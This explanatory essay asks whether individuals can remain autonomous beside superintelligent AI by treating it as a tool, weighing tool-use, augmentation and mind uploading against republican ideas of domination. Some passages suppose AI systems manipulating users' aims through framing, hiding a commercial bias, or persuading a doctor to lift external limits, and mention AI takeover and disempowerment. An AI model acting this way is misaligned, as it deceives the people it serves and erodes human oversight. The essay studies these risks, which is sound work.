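# Can individuals stay autonomous alongside superintelligent machines by using them only as tools?

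## What it would mean to stay independent of a superintelligent machine

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher David Chalmers compared the gap to the one between humans and mice in *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of his 2010 article on the subject. In the 2010 article, he described four possibilities for people in a world with such machines. People might die out (extinction), or live on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side inhabits its own virtual world (isolation). They might also live alongside the machines as inferiors (inferiority), or become superintelligent themselves (integration).

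No superintelligence exists as of late 2026. Today's AI systems are improving quickly, but they offer only partial evidence about machines that would outdo people at almost everything.

Chalmers favoured integration, in which people become the machines' peers, and he judged the options mainly by what would be good for the people living through them. He thought isolation would put many people off because it is a cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. He objected to inferiority, in which people live alongside machines superior to them, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than human brains, so a shared life might not work. His deeper objection was that it would threaten to make human lives much less significant. He granted that inferiority might appeal more if the machines cared about human happiness above all else, but he still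 thought it far better to be their peers. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) acknowledges that people would probably have to give up their biological brains in the end to become peers.

Some people want none of the four options. They would like to keep their human minds, live in the same world as the machines, and use the machines instrumentally. Instrumental use means using a machine for ends one has set oneself, while keeping the judgment and the practical freedom to stop. It could count as a fifth option, or as a tolerable form of inferiority in which a person is less able than the machine but not lower in standing. A patient knows less medicine than her surgeon and can still refuse the operation, but her refusal holds because laws, courts and other surgeons support it. Anyone who hopes for the same relation with a superintelligence has to say what would protect a person's refusal in that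 case.

On either description, using the machines only as tools addresses Chalmers's worry about significance better than his worry about speed. Someone who decides what the machines are for still has something important to do. But if they work far faster than she can think, she approves or rejects results she had no time to follow.

Suppose an architect works alone and decides which commissions to take and what makes a building good. She uses AI only for tasks she chooses, such as checking structural loads or drafting a planning application, and does the design herself. Most people would call her independent. What could end her independence depends on what autonomy consists of.

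### Three parts of autonomy

Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own aims and judgments and act on them without being subject to another's will. Its three parts are competence to judge, aims of one's own, and freedom from domination.

The first two are standard in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) groups the usual requirements into competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competency includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity is harder to define. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt influentially proposed that a desire is a person's own when she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. A smoker's craving for a cigarette fails this test if she wishes she did not have it.

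Critics answer that manipulation can change the higher-level wish as easily as the craving, so each endorsement would need another endorsement behind it, without end. Some philosophers therefore ask how a person came to have her aims. A persuasive machine told to satisfy someone's desires could do so by changing them, and if it did this thoroughly, she would endorse the new ones. She would then pass Frankfurt's test, but she might fail one that considers how she acquired those desires.

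Freedom from domination is an idea from the republican tradition in political thought, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* develops the idea by comparing it with two rivals. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is unfree only when something blocks the option she prefers. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He concluded that a person is free only if every door is open, including the doors she has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If someone can shut a door whenever he likes, anyone who walks through it does so with his permission, even if he never shuts it. Pettit's examples are the slave of a kindly master and the employee whose boss may fire her at will. Both may do as they please for years, but they depend throughout on another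 person's goodwill.

The republican remedy is to reduce the master's power, and improving his character is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so avoids the whip more and more often. He is better off, but it would be odd to call him freer. By the same reasoning, people would not be free under a superintelligence that nobody could check or overrule, even if it treated them well.

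*Digital Domination (2025)* applies this conception of liberty to AI, and describes domination as the power to interfere at one's own discretion, without regard for the weaker party's wishes and without having to account for it. The architect's doorkeeper today is probably a company, which can raise the price of her software, change how it behaves or close her account. The company has much less power over her than a slaveholder has over a slave, but domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

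She could lose any one of the three parts and keep the others. Suppose she lets software do her structural calculations for fifteen years, until she can no longer tell a sound answer from an unsound one. She has lost her competence in that part of the work, though her taste is still her own and nobody commands her. Or suppose she still judges structures well, but came to like glass atriums because an assistant always showed her those drawings first and praised them most. Then it is doubtful whether her aims are her own. Or she may be skilled and clear about what she wants, but depend on a single company for the only software that planning offices accept, on terms the company can change at any time.

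The parts still depend on one another. On the republican view, someone can be politically free even if her habits rule her, because being undominated doesn't require self-mastery. But Pettit also holds that a person is free to make a choice only if she is able to make it. If the architect can no longer work without the machine, it does her little good that no rule forbids working without it.

Some philosophers would not count freedom from domination as part of autonomy. On a common distinction, freedom concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentic. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person is autonomous if she freely, rationally and without manipulation chooses to live under someone else's command. On a procedural view, she remains autonomous because of how she chose, but on a substantive view, her subjection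 ends her autonomy however she entered it. Critics of the substantive view object that it reserves the word "autonomy" for ways of life the theorist approves of, and a nun under a vow of obedience might raise the same objection. Still, the substantive view better fits the hope of staying independent of a superintelligence, because people who hope to remain their own masters don't want to live under its command, even if they chose it freely and well.

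### Three ways to lose a separate standing

Absorption is the loss of a person's separate standing. It can happen when people delegate their decisions, merge with a machine, or depend on a machine-run economy they cannot influence.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence (a system that can do a wide range of human tasks by itself) that is smarter than people and acts in their best interests. People hand it one decision after another because it decides better. Their own skills decay, and institutions come to prefer its judgment to theirs. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian legally takes over the affairs of someone who cannot manage them. People could then either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to the system.

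The scenario usefully avoids assuming a hostile machine, but its argument is weaker. Krook assumes that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, and also that deciding for oneself becomes illogical once the machine decides better. These assumptions are in tension. If autonomy is worth that much, it is logical to accept a somewhat worse result to keep it, as the architect does when she prefers her own floor plan to a cleverer one. His claim works better as a prediction that people will trade autonomy for convenience, whether or not they should. He also relies on the idea that people deprived of freedom cannot be truly happy, which is a doubtful basis for his case. Pettit, by contrast, can explain what is wrong with a kindly master even if the slave is content.

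Delegation need not end this way. In one of Pettit's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can frustrate her wishes for a day at a time, but he doesn't dominate her, because he acts on her instructions and answers to her for how he carries them out. The architect who lets a program reject any drawing that breaks the fire code is in much the same position. Delegation turns into absorption when the architect can no longer tell whether the program follows her instructions, or can no longer withdraw its power to reject her drawings.

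A person can also rely on help and still be autonomous. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) cites work on the "scaffolding", including technology, that people need to develop and keep their autonomy. For example, someone who cannot speak gains autonomy from a machine that speaks for her.

Merging is an extreme form of augmentation, which means raising a person's own abilities through external aids, implants, genetic change or brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). In merging, person and machine are linked so closely that they think as one system. Chalmers's integration includes this outcome, and he counted integration as the best option available, so it is disputed whether merging is absorption at all. Much depends on whose aims the joined system pursues and who owns the artificial half. If a company leases out that half and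 can alter it remotely, it controls both the person's access to the machine and part of how the person thinks.

A person can become economically dependent without any change in how she thinks. Pettit describes how poverty, or rules that favour employers in bargaining with workers, leave people open to domination by whoever holds the stronger position, which he calls structural domination. A person with no income except what a machine-run economy allots her would be an extreme case. His theory is harder to apply if no agent runs that economy, because he holds that only agents, whether people or corporate bodies, can dominate. Impersonal forces can still take away her capacity to choose, and some other republican writers allow that structures themselves can dominate. The distinction may matter little to the person affected, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because it is much less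 clear how to hold a market to account than a company.

### The inner question and the outer question

The ideal of using machines without being dominated by them is older than AI. The philosopher Martin Heidegger stated it in his 1955 "Memorial Address", a speech about the atomic age. He thought it foolish to attack technology blindly, since everyone depends on it, but he also thought people slip into bondage to their devices without noticing. His answer was to use devices while staying free enough to let them go at any time, and to refuse to let them dominate people and distort human nature. He called this attitude *Gelassenheit*, translated as "releasement".

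Heidegger did not think this attitude would come by itself. He distinguished calculative thinking, in which people plan and compute towards a given purpose, from meditative thinking, in which they ask what the purpose means. He said both were necessary, and that the great danger was that people would come to accept calculative thinking as the only kind. On this view, the architect may use any program that works out how to fit forty flats on a site, provided she keeps asking whether the site should have forty flats.

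Heidegger believed that a person could use devices properly without being changed by them at her core. Researchers can study whether anyone can do this with a machine that talks, advises and remembers. *Situating Vulnerability (2026)*, an ethical framework for human-like AI, identifies two ways a user might fail. The system may sway her decision through warmth, framing and repetition without her noticing the pressure, or it may gradually take over functions she once performed herself. Such a user may be entirely satisfied, so her saying that she feels in charge is weak evidence that she is. *AI-Mediated Self (2026)*, a review of research on human–computer interaction, similarly distinguishes material autonomy, which is real authority to decide and the practical capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, which is the feeling of being free.

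The outer question is whether the user can keep to limits that rivals ignore. Heidegger offers almost no help with it. In the same address he said that no individual, commission or conference could brake or direct the course of the atomic age, and that no merely human organization could master it. The freedom he described depends on how a person relates to technology, whatever technology does to the world around her. But the architect may keep her judgment intact and still lose commissions to a firm whose machines design whole buildings in an afternoon. If she sticks to her rule, she becomes a holdout, a person who limits her use of AI while others do not, and she has to live on whatever work is left. If she relaxes it to stay in business, she hands over tasks that she would rather have kept and may later be unable to take back.

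## The case that people can go on using AI as a tool

People often direct experts who know far more than they do. A patient can refuse her surgeon's operation, an employer hires engineers whose work he could not do himself, and heads of state give orders to generals. In 1951 Harry Truman, who had fought only as an artillery captain in the First World War, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in the middle of the Korean War. MacArthur knew far more about fighting wars, but the Constitution gave Truman the command. Optimists about AI argue that a machine could likewise know more than any human and still work for the people who use it, because being better at something does not by itself put anyone in charge.

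Anyone who expects superior machines to end human independence therefore also needs to show that ability brings power and that people lose power when machines gain it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales addresses the second claim. He mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. Optimists would dispute that assumption. A machine might be easier to direct than MacArthur was, since it has no career to protect and its user can ask another machine to check its work with little effort.

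The analogy is weakest where it relies on what human experts are like. A client can use a lifetime's experience of people to guess when an adviser is hiding something. Human experts are slow, so a patient can take a week to think before anything irreversible happens. There are many of them and they train in different places, so a second opinion is worth having, whereas two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. A surgeon who operates against a patient's will can lose her licence or go to prison. Nobody can punish a machine that way, though a court can hold its maker or user liable.

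An optimist can reply that people should build equivalent protections for machines, though the position's main advocates disagree about what those protections would be.

### A machine that serves each person's aims

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants to give everyone their own superintelligence. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he describes a system that would help people achieve their goals, create what they want to see in the world and become who they aspire to be. By contrast, he says, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output".

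He argues from history that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that technology has since let much of humanity spend less time on subsistence and more on pursuits they choose. He also holds that progress has always come from individuals following their own aspirations. If so, giving each person a superintelligent machine to use would continue this pattern.

The history gives him only limited support. People who left farming found other work that machines could not do, but a superintelligence might leave much less of it. He also says little in the letter about how the machine would stay obedient, beyond promising to be rigorous about "novel safety concerns".

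Zuckerberg's plan for the product raises a further difficulty. He expects the most useful system to be one that "knows us deeply", and he expects people to use it through devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do all day. Such a system would be unusually well placed to learn a person's aims and to change them. It would also run on Meta's infrastructure. A developer can reduce its hold over users by releasing a model openly, so that they can run it on their own computers and keep it unchanged. But Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Someone whose personal superintelligence stays on Meta's computers has what Pettit would call a doorkeeper, even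 if the system does what she wants today.

### A machine with limits built in

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, would build the protection into the machine's design. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes very advanced systems that mostly keep to particular fields and have tight restrictions on acting without supervision. His main example is medicine, where he has in mind a machine that is far better than any doctor at diagnosis and is limited to that work. He reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for its readers, while human doctors solved about 20% at best and needed many more expensive tests. These are the company's own figures, and results on published puzzles may not carry over to hospital patients.

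The analogy with human experts is much more convincing when the machine is specialised. A surgeon is superior to her patient only in medicine, and so would a diagnostic system be. But a machine that also outdid people at law, finance, engineering and persuasion would be superior in all the fields they might use to check it.

Suleyman writes that nobody he has met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, has a reassuring answer for how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Every laboratory and government would have to contain such a system forever. He proposes building something else, even if it is less capable. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

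It is less clear that Microsoft's plans fit the description. Alongside the medical system, Suleyman wants to offer everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and that adapts to "the contours of our life". Such a companion is hard to call a specialised machine. He says it should push back when this is in the user's interest, which might help her keep her own judgment, but someone would have to decide what is in her interest.

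He also acknowledges that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that accepts limits could lose to one that does not. He calls this a collective action problem and says that companies and governments would have to coordinate to solve it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would go further and require by law that AI remain a tool. The section "The case that independence needs collective limits on AI" covers his proposal.

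In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an article for Project Syndicate, Suleyman writes that the technology must stay "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". But a machine could be subordinate to humanity without being subordinate to the person using it. It might follow rules that a government or Microsoft had set and refuse any of her instructions that broke them, which would sometimes be good. Suleyman is still making a different promise from Zuckerberg's, one that protects humanity as a whole better than it protects individuals.

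### Controls outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call it a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They think staying in control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs.

They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, so they do not claim that people could control a superintelligence. In a summary that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, they split intelligence into capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment and think it matters more than intelligence. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player but cannot change the rules of a tournament or spend the prize money. They also argue that AI should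 be compared with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people, because humans have always used tools to become more capable.

People can therefore control a system by limiting what it can do in the world, whatever goes on inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that many of the limits on AI should be external, so that a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Suppose a hospital allows a program to suggest prescriptions but not to issue them. A better program would make better suggestions, but the pharmacist would still need a doctor's signature. The doctor would also remain subject to malpractice law and professional codes, which would provide the accountability that seemed to be missing from the expert analogy.

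Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes. They think this would give up most of the benefit of automation, so the approver would either start to approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect people to develop other forms of oversight, and they predict that controlling AI will take up a growing share of human work.

One objection is that a capable enough system might obtain power nobody gave it, for example by talking the doctor into signing. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction about persuasion matters a great deal to their case, because there is usually a person who can lift the external limits on a system. The section "Do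 the machines remain tools?" covers whether systems that plan and act on their own still count as tools.

The other half of their case is that adoption will be slow. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: a method is invented, companies build products with it, people try those products, and people then reorganise their lives and work around them. He and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. In their guide, they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

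If adoption is slow, societies have time to write liability rules, and someone who limits her use of AI will not suddenly lose her livelihood. But the figures describe how people used much weaker systems from 2023 to 2025, so they give little evidence of how fast a firm would adopt a machine that could do the whole job. The share of people using "thinking" models also rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model for its users. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, since a slow change can still have unprecedented results.

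Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, and that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. By June 2026 OpenAI was saying that AI systems, working with its own researchers, might do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. This is a company's forecast about itself, but it concerns the kind of self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor say would cast doubt on their thesis.

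### OpenAI's version, and who sells the tool

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), the plan that contains that forecast, also restates the optimistic position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, write that AI should help people do more of what they choose and should not "replace human judgment about what matters". They call full automation unfulfilling and dangerous, and say that a key role for people in the long run will be "deciding what is worth doing". Like Zuckerberg, they want to give everyone on Earth a personal system, in their case an AGI (artificial general intelligence).

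Altman put the point more simply on X, saying that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* discussed the remark alongside the case of King, the maker of Candy Crush, which laid off developers who had just finished building AI tools to design its levels. The tools augmented the employer rather than those developers.

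Altman's other predictions are hard to reconcile with this. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in March 2026 that chief executives, presidents and top scientists would eventually be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. The expert analogy depends on these people. Truman could dismiss MacArthur because he could appoint another general and carry on as president. A president who can't do the job without AI may choose between suppliers, if there are several, but can't stop using AI altogether.

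Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all stand to profit from products their leaders describe as tools of personal empowerment. This doesn't make the leaders wrong, and Suleyman admits things a salesman might leave out. But a company's assurance that users will stay in control is weak evidence that they will, especially when the company earns more as its product becomes harder to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor have a much smaller stake, a book on their thesis due in 2027. But they doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, so most of those who promise individuals control of a superintelligence are building it themselves.

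### The argument in three premises

Put as an argument about one person, the position has three premises:

1. The machine remains an instrument of its user.
2. The user keeps their own judgment while using it.
3. The user can limit or stop their use without ruin.

If all three hold, a person can use a machine far more capable than she is and remain autonomous. Later sections test all three against the evidence. None of the advocates states the argument in exactly this form, and each defends some parts better than others. Zuckerberg, for instance, says a lot about whose aims the machine should serve but almost nothing about whether a person could realistically refuse it.

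The architect who uses AI only for tasks she chooses shows why the argument needs every premise. Suppose her judgment is sound and she could stop using the machine tomorrow, but it favours materials whose makers pay the company that runs it, without telling her. Then she is working partly for someone else. The machine therefore has to be an instrument *of its user*, and it isn't enough for somebody to control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought which holds that the operators of a superintelligence will keep control of it, and that the first of them to succeed will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

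If someone has lost the skill to check a machine's designs, their instructions are only formally their own, even if the machine follows them obediently. Altman and Pachocki hope that people will decide what is worth doing, but people can do that only if they are able to judge the answers they get.

Even if the architect can check the AI's work, she can't realistically exercise her right to stop using it if stopping would ruin her. The expert analogy hides this problem because patients don't compete with one another as architects do. A patient who refuses an operation bears the medical consequences, but she doesn't lose her place to one who accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor already see some of this pressure. They observe that people constantly hear they will be left behind if they don't adopt AI, and that competition in legal services and scientific research turns productivity gains into an arms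 race.

The premises also affect one another. A user has some leverage over the company that supplies the machine only if she can stop using it; otherwise she must accept whatever terms the company sets. The better the machine serves her, the less she practises the skills she would need to check it, and the harder it would be to go without it. The optimists therefore have to show that all three premises can hold at once for a superintelligent machine.

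## The case that people must augment themselves to keep up

Someone who uses a superintelligent machine as a tool still thinks with a human brain. She reads its answers at a human pace and can check them only against her own memory and experience. Some people believe these limits will defeat the plan to use such machines only as tools. They agree that she needs sound judgment to stay in charge, but they doubt that an unaided brain could supply it for long. In their view, people who don't augment themselves will become the machines' inferiors, so anyone who wants to remain a peer has to raise her own abilities and, in the end, probably join her mind to a computer.

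### Why supporters think tools are not enough

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answers the tool optimists most directly. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he praises tools that improve human thinking without replacing it, such as AI drawing programs. But he expects that somebody will eventually build a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government prevents it, and he doubts that people working tools by hand could compete with it. He would start with brain–computer interfaces, devices that carry signals from the brain to a computer or back. These could shorten each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include biological improvements to the brain and uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer. Buterin thinks a path like this is the most natural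 way for people to keep real agency and not end up as the machines' pets.

A faster connection would not be enough by itself. If a program could send the architect four hundred floor plans in a second, she would still need an afternoon to compare them. On this argument, people would therefore have to change the brain itself and, as Chalmers concluded, probably give it up.

Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* argues that two species that both want to dominate will fight, so people and machines should become "one team". Otherwise, people might serve only as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. Altman thought superhuman AI was inevitable unless humanity destroyed itself first, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

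He also thought the merge had already begun. His evidence was that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He had been extremely addicted to the internet himself until he made a real effort to resist. These examples are an odd argument for merging, since they describe people losing control of their attention. Altman's argument about conflict also has a gap, because if some people merge with some machines, the joined systems might still fight each other or the people who had not merged.

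Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to Mint's *From Musk to Meta*, a 2026 opinion column, he presents its implants as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent AI that might one day go awry. Firstpost's *Smartphones to soon become obsolete* (2024) also quotes him as predicting "no phones, just Neuralinks".

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence, and he expects the change to be far advanced by 2045. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* critically quotes his warning that those who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Oreskovic's (2026) *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* reports that in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain–computer interface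 that uses inhaled nanoparticles and needs no surgery.

In a talk at the 2026 TED conference, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the audience that a colleague would get a brain chip first, and that they would hold out for a while, as they had with the smartphone, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", he said, according to a Politico article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted.

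Smartphones do show that convenience and other people's expectations can lead people to adopt a technology they first refused. But anyone can leave a phone at home, and getting one doesn't require brain surgery. Phoenix is also only predicting that people will give in. If he is right, a person who gets the chip to keep her job will have kept up without having had much choice.

According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of the talk, Phoenix also compares the coming merger to one about two billion years ago, when one cell took in another that became the mitochondrion, the part that powers complex cells. In his account, the two stopped competing and formed a new whole. He argues that AI that stays separate from people will replace them because it keeps getting smarter, faster and cheaper. But the mitochondrion's ancestor was a free-living bacterium,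 and although its descendants prospered inside the cell, they have lost most of their genes and cannot survive outside it. If people are to play the bacterium's part, the comparison implies that they would be absorbed and lose their independence.

Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". The alternative it considers is a set of limits that governments could enforce only through unprecedented surveillance and coercion.

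An unaided person would be less able than a superintelligence by definition. Whether augmentation would make her its equal is much less certain, since the machines can keep improving too and her biological part may hold her back. (The section "Can a person, augmented or not, still add anything?" covers what implants and genetic selection have achieved so far.) Less able people are also not always controlled by more able ones. A patient, for example, can refuse an operation her surgeon recommends. Supporters of augmentation need to show that protections like this right to refuse would fail against a superintelligence, and that an augmented person would do better without them.

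### What each kind of augmentation leaves of a person

"Augmentation" covers very different things. An external aid, such as a notebook, smart glasses or an AI assistant, does not act directly on the brain. Users may lose skills they stop practising, but they can put the aid down and start practising again.

An implant also leaves the original brain in place and adds a connection to it, though removing it takes surgery. Its effect on autonomy depends largely on whether it only reads brain signals or also writes them. A device that only reads can act on what a person has decided, while one that writes can change what she feels before she decides. Doctors treated one woman's severe depression with electrodes that detect and interrupt the brain activity behind her worst symptoms. She wanted this, and on balance it probably made her more herself. But someone else could use the same ability to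 alter a person's aims without her noticing.

Phoenix expects implants to grow from about a thousand connections with the brain to perhaps a million, which he thinks could let people learn a language in an afternoon or share memories. He also expects people to find it harder to tell their own thoughts from the AI's. By then an implant would change how the rest of the mind works as well as add to it.

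Genetic change is a poor way for anyone alive today to keep up. Choosing or editing an embryo's genes affects who is born and leaves the parents as they were. Altman's remark that humans will be the first species to "design our own descendants" is about the survival of a lineage, and it offers little to the people doing the designing. Parents might also use implants to augment their children. Mint reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until devices like Neuralink's can augment them while their brains are still developing. Neuralink's head surgeon has suggested that Wang may be planning around capabilities that won't work as he imagines. Even if they did, the child would have no say in being augmented.

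Uploading leaves the least of the original body. Chalmers describes three forms. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer and load its structure into a computer, destroying the brain. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and then replace them one at a time. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to copy it and leaves the original intact. Whether the person survives any of these is a philosophical question, and it matters to anyone thinking of augmenting herself to survive as the machines' equal.

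### Would the augmented person be the same person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that merging with AI could end the person who hoped to benefit from it. Her 2019 book *Artificial You* examines a view common among enthusiasts for merging, that a mind is a pattern of information, rather like software, and could survive a move to different hardware. If that were so, a copy could run on a computer while the original person was still alive, and they would be two people with the same pattern. Enhancement is also a problem for this view, because if a person is her pattern, a large enough change to it may leave somebody else in her place. Schneider doesn't claim to know how large that change would be. She recommends humility, because a mistake could be fatal and other people might not be able to tell.

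Chalmers gives the best-known reply. He asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

On consciousness, he asks the reader to imagine replacing a brain piece by piece. He assumes that a computer could imitate every part that matters, and that each new part affects its neighbours exactly as the old one did. The person therefore behaves just as she would have without the operation. She says she is conscious throughout, and might not notice that anything has happened. There are then three possibilities for her consciousness.

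Her consciousness could vanish suddenly when a single part of her brain is replaced. Chalmers answers by dividing that part into ten smaller parts and replacing them one at a time. Either her consciousness now fades over several steps, or it vanishes when one of the smaller parts is replaced, and he can divide that part again. If it keeps vanishing suddenly, the loss of all experience would eventually have to depend on replacing one neuron or something smaller, and he finds this extremely unlikely.

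Her consciousness could also fade gradually. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white while insisting that the sky is as blue as ever. She would be deeply wrong about her own experience without lying or being confused in any ordinary way, since her thinking would all work as before. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too.

That leaves persistence, in which her consciousness remains whole throughout. If it does so at every step, the finished upload is conscious too.

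This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as strong as the reasons for ruling out the other two outcomes. Those who think consciousness depends on biology can accept that her experience would fade. Chalmers stipulates that the new parts produce the same behaviour, so she would insist that she sees blue whether or not she does, and her insisting is no evidence either way. Chalmers grants that it is logically possible for gradual uploading to turn everyone into zombies (beings that act normally but feel nothing). He adds that people would stop taking this possibility seriously once their friends and relatives had been uploaded and seemed fine. He is probably right about what people would come to believe, but that doesn't show that the uploaded people would be conscious.

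Even if preserving a brain's organisation preserves consciousness, it doesn't guarantee that the same person survives. Chalmers gives the example of an exact twin who has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as he does. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival wouldn't save him.

He gives two opposing arguments. Suppose a scanner copies Dave into a computer without harming him. Most people would say that the man who walks out of the clinic is Dave and the one in the computer is a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the original would make the copy Dave.

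Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that replacing 1% of his brain turns him into someone else, so he should be the same person after each operation as before it. If so, Dave is still the same person after 100 months, when he has no biological brain left. A critic can say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies a little each month. Chalmers replies that the body already replaces the matter in people's brains over the years, and few people think this is killing them.

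Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. Philosophers are divided about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that he cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that the person dies.

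The gradual argument applies less well to augmentation than to uploading, because it assumes that each new part does exactly what the old part did, and people who augment themselves to keep up want the new parts to do *more*. Chalmers believes a person could survive this too, if surgeons overhauled her mind one component at a time and she remained reasonably continuous with her previous self at each stage. That is plausible, since adults think very differently from the toddlers they once were. But small changes can add up, and after a century of upgrades the architect might have no interest in buildings, or in anything else she cared about when she agreed to the first upgrade. She would be the same person, but it would still be unclear whether her aims were her own.

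The need to keep up also discourages people from waiting for the safest method. Chalmers trusts gradual uploading most, but he warns that it may not be available in his lifetime. Someone who wants to live longer can try to wait for it, but a person augmenting herself because machines and colleagues are overtaking her has a reason to accept a quicker method whose effects on her identity are much less certain.

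### Who controls the added part

A person may never own her implant the way she owns her brain. A company makes the device, updates its software and can read the signals it collects. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the device even though she wanted to keep it.

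Venture capital investment in neurotechnology rose from $293 million to $2.3 billion in the decade to 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by Mint. In January 2026, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain–computer interface company. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a critical blog post, treats the deal as the commercial side of what Altman had presented as humanity's best hope. People who take Altman's advice might get both the implant and the AI connected to it from companies he helps to run.

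Uploading would make this dependence complete. The Nation's article raises the question of who would own the computers that digital minds run on. The owner could slow a mind down, copy it or switch it off, which is more power than any employer has over an employee.

Lawmakers have so far focused on what companies may learn from the brain. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on neural data, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). The federal health privacy law covers data that doctors and hospitals collect, but not data from most consumer devices. Several states have filled part of the gap. By June 2026, Vermont had become the fifth state to classify neural data as sensitive, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026).

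| State | Takes effect | What companies must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Obtain consent before they collect, process or disclose neural data | May cover only data for identifying people |
| California | January 2025 | Give notice and let people opt out of some uses | Does not require consent in advance |
| Montana | October 2025 | Obtain consent, and ask separately before they sell the data or use it for marketing | May reach few companies |
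| Connecticut | July 2026 | Obtain consent and assess the effects on privacy every year | Covers only the brain and spinal cord |
| Vermont | January 2027 or 2028 | Obtain consent and keep to stated purposes | Not yet in force |

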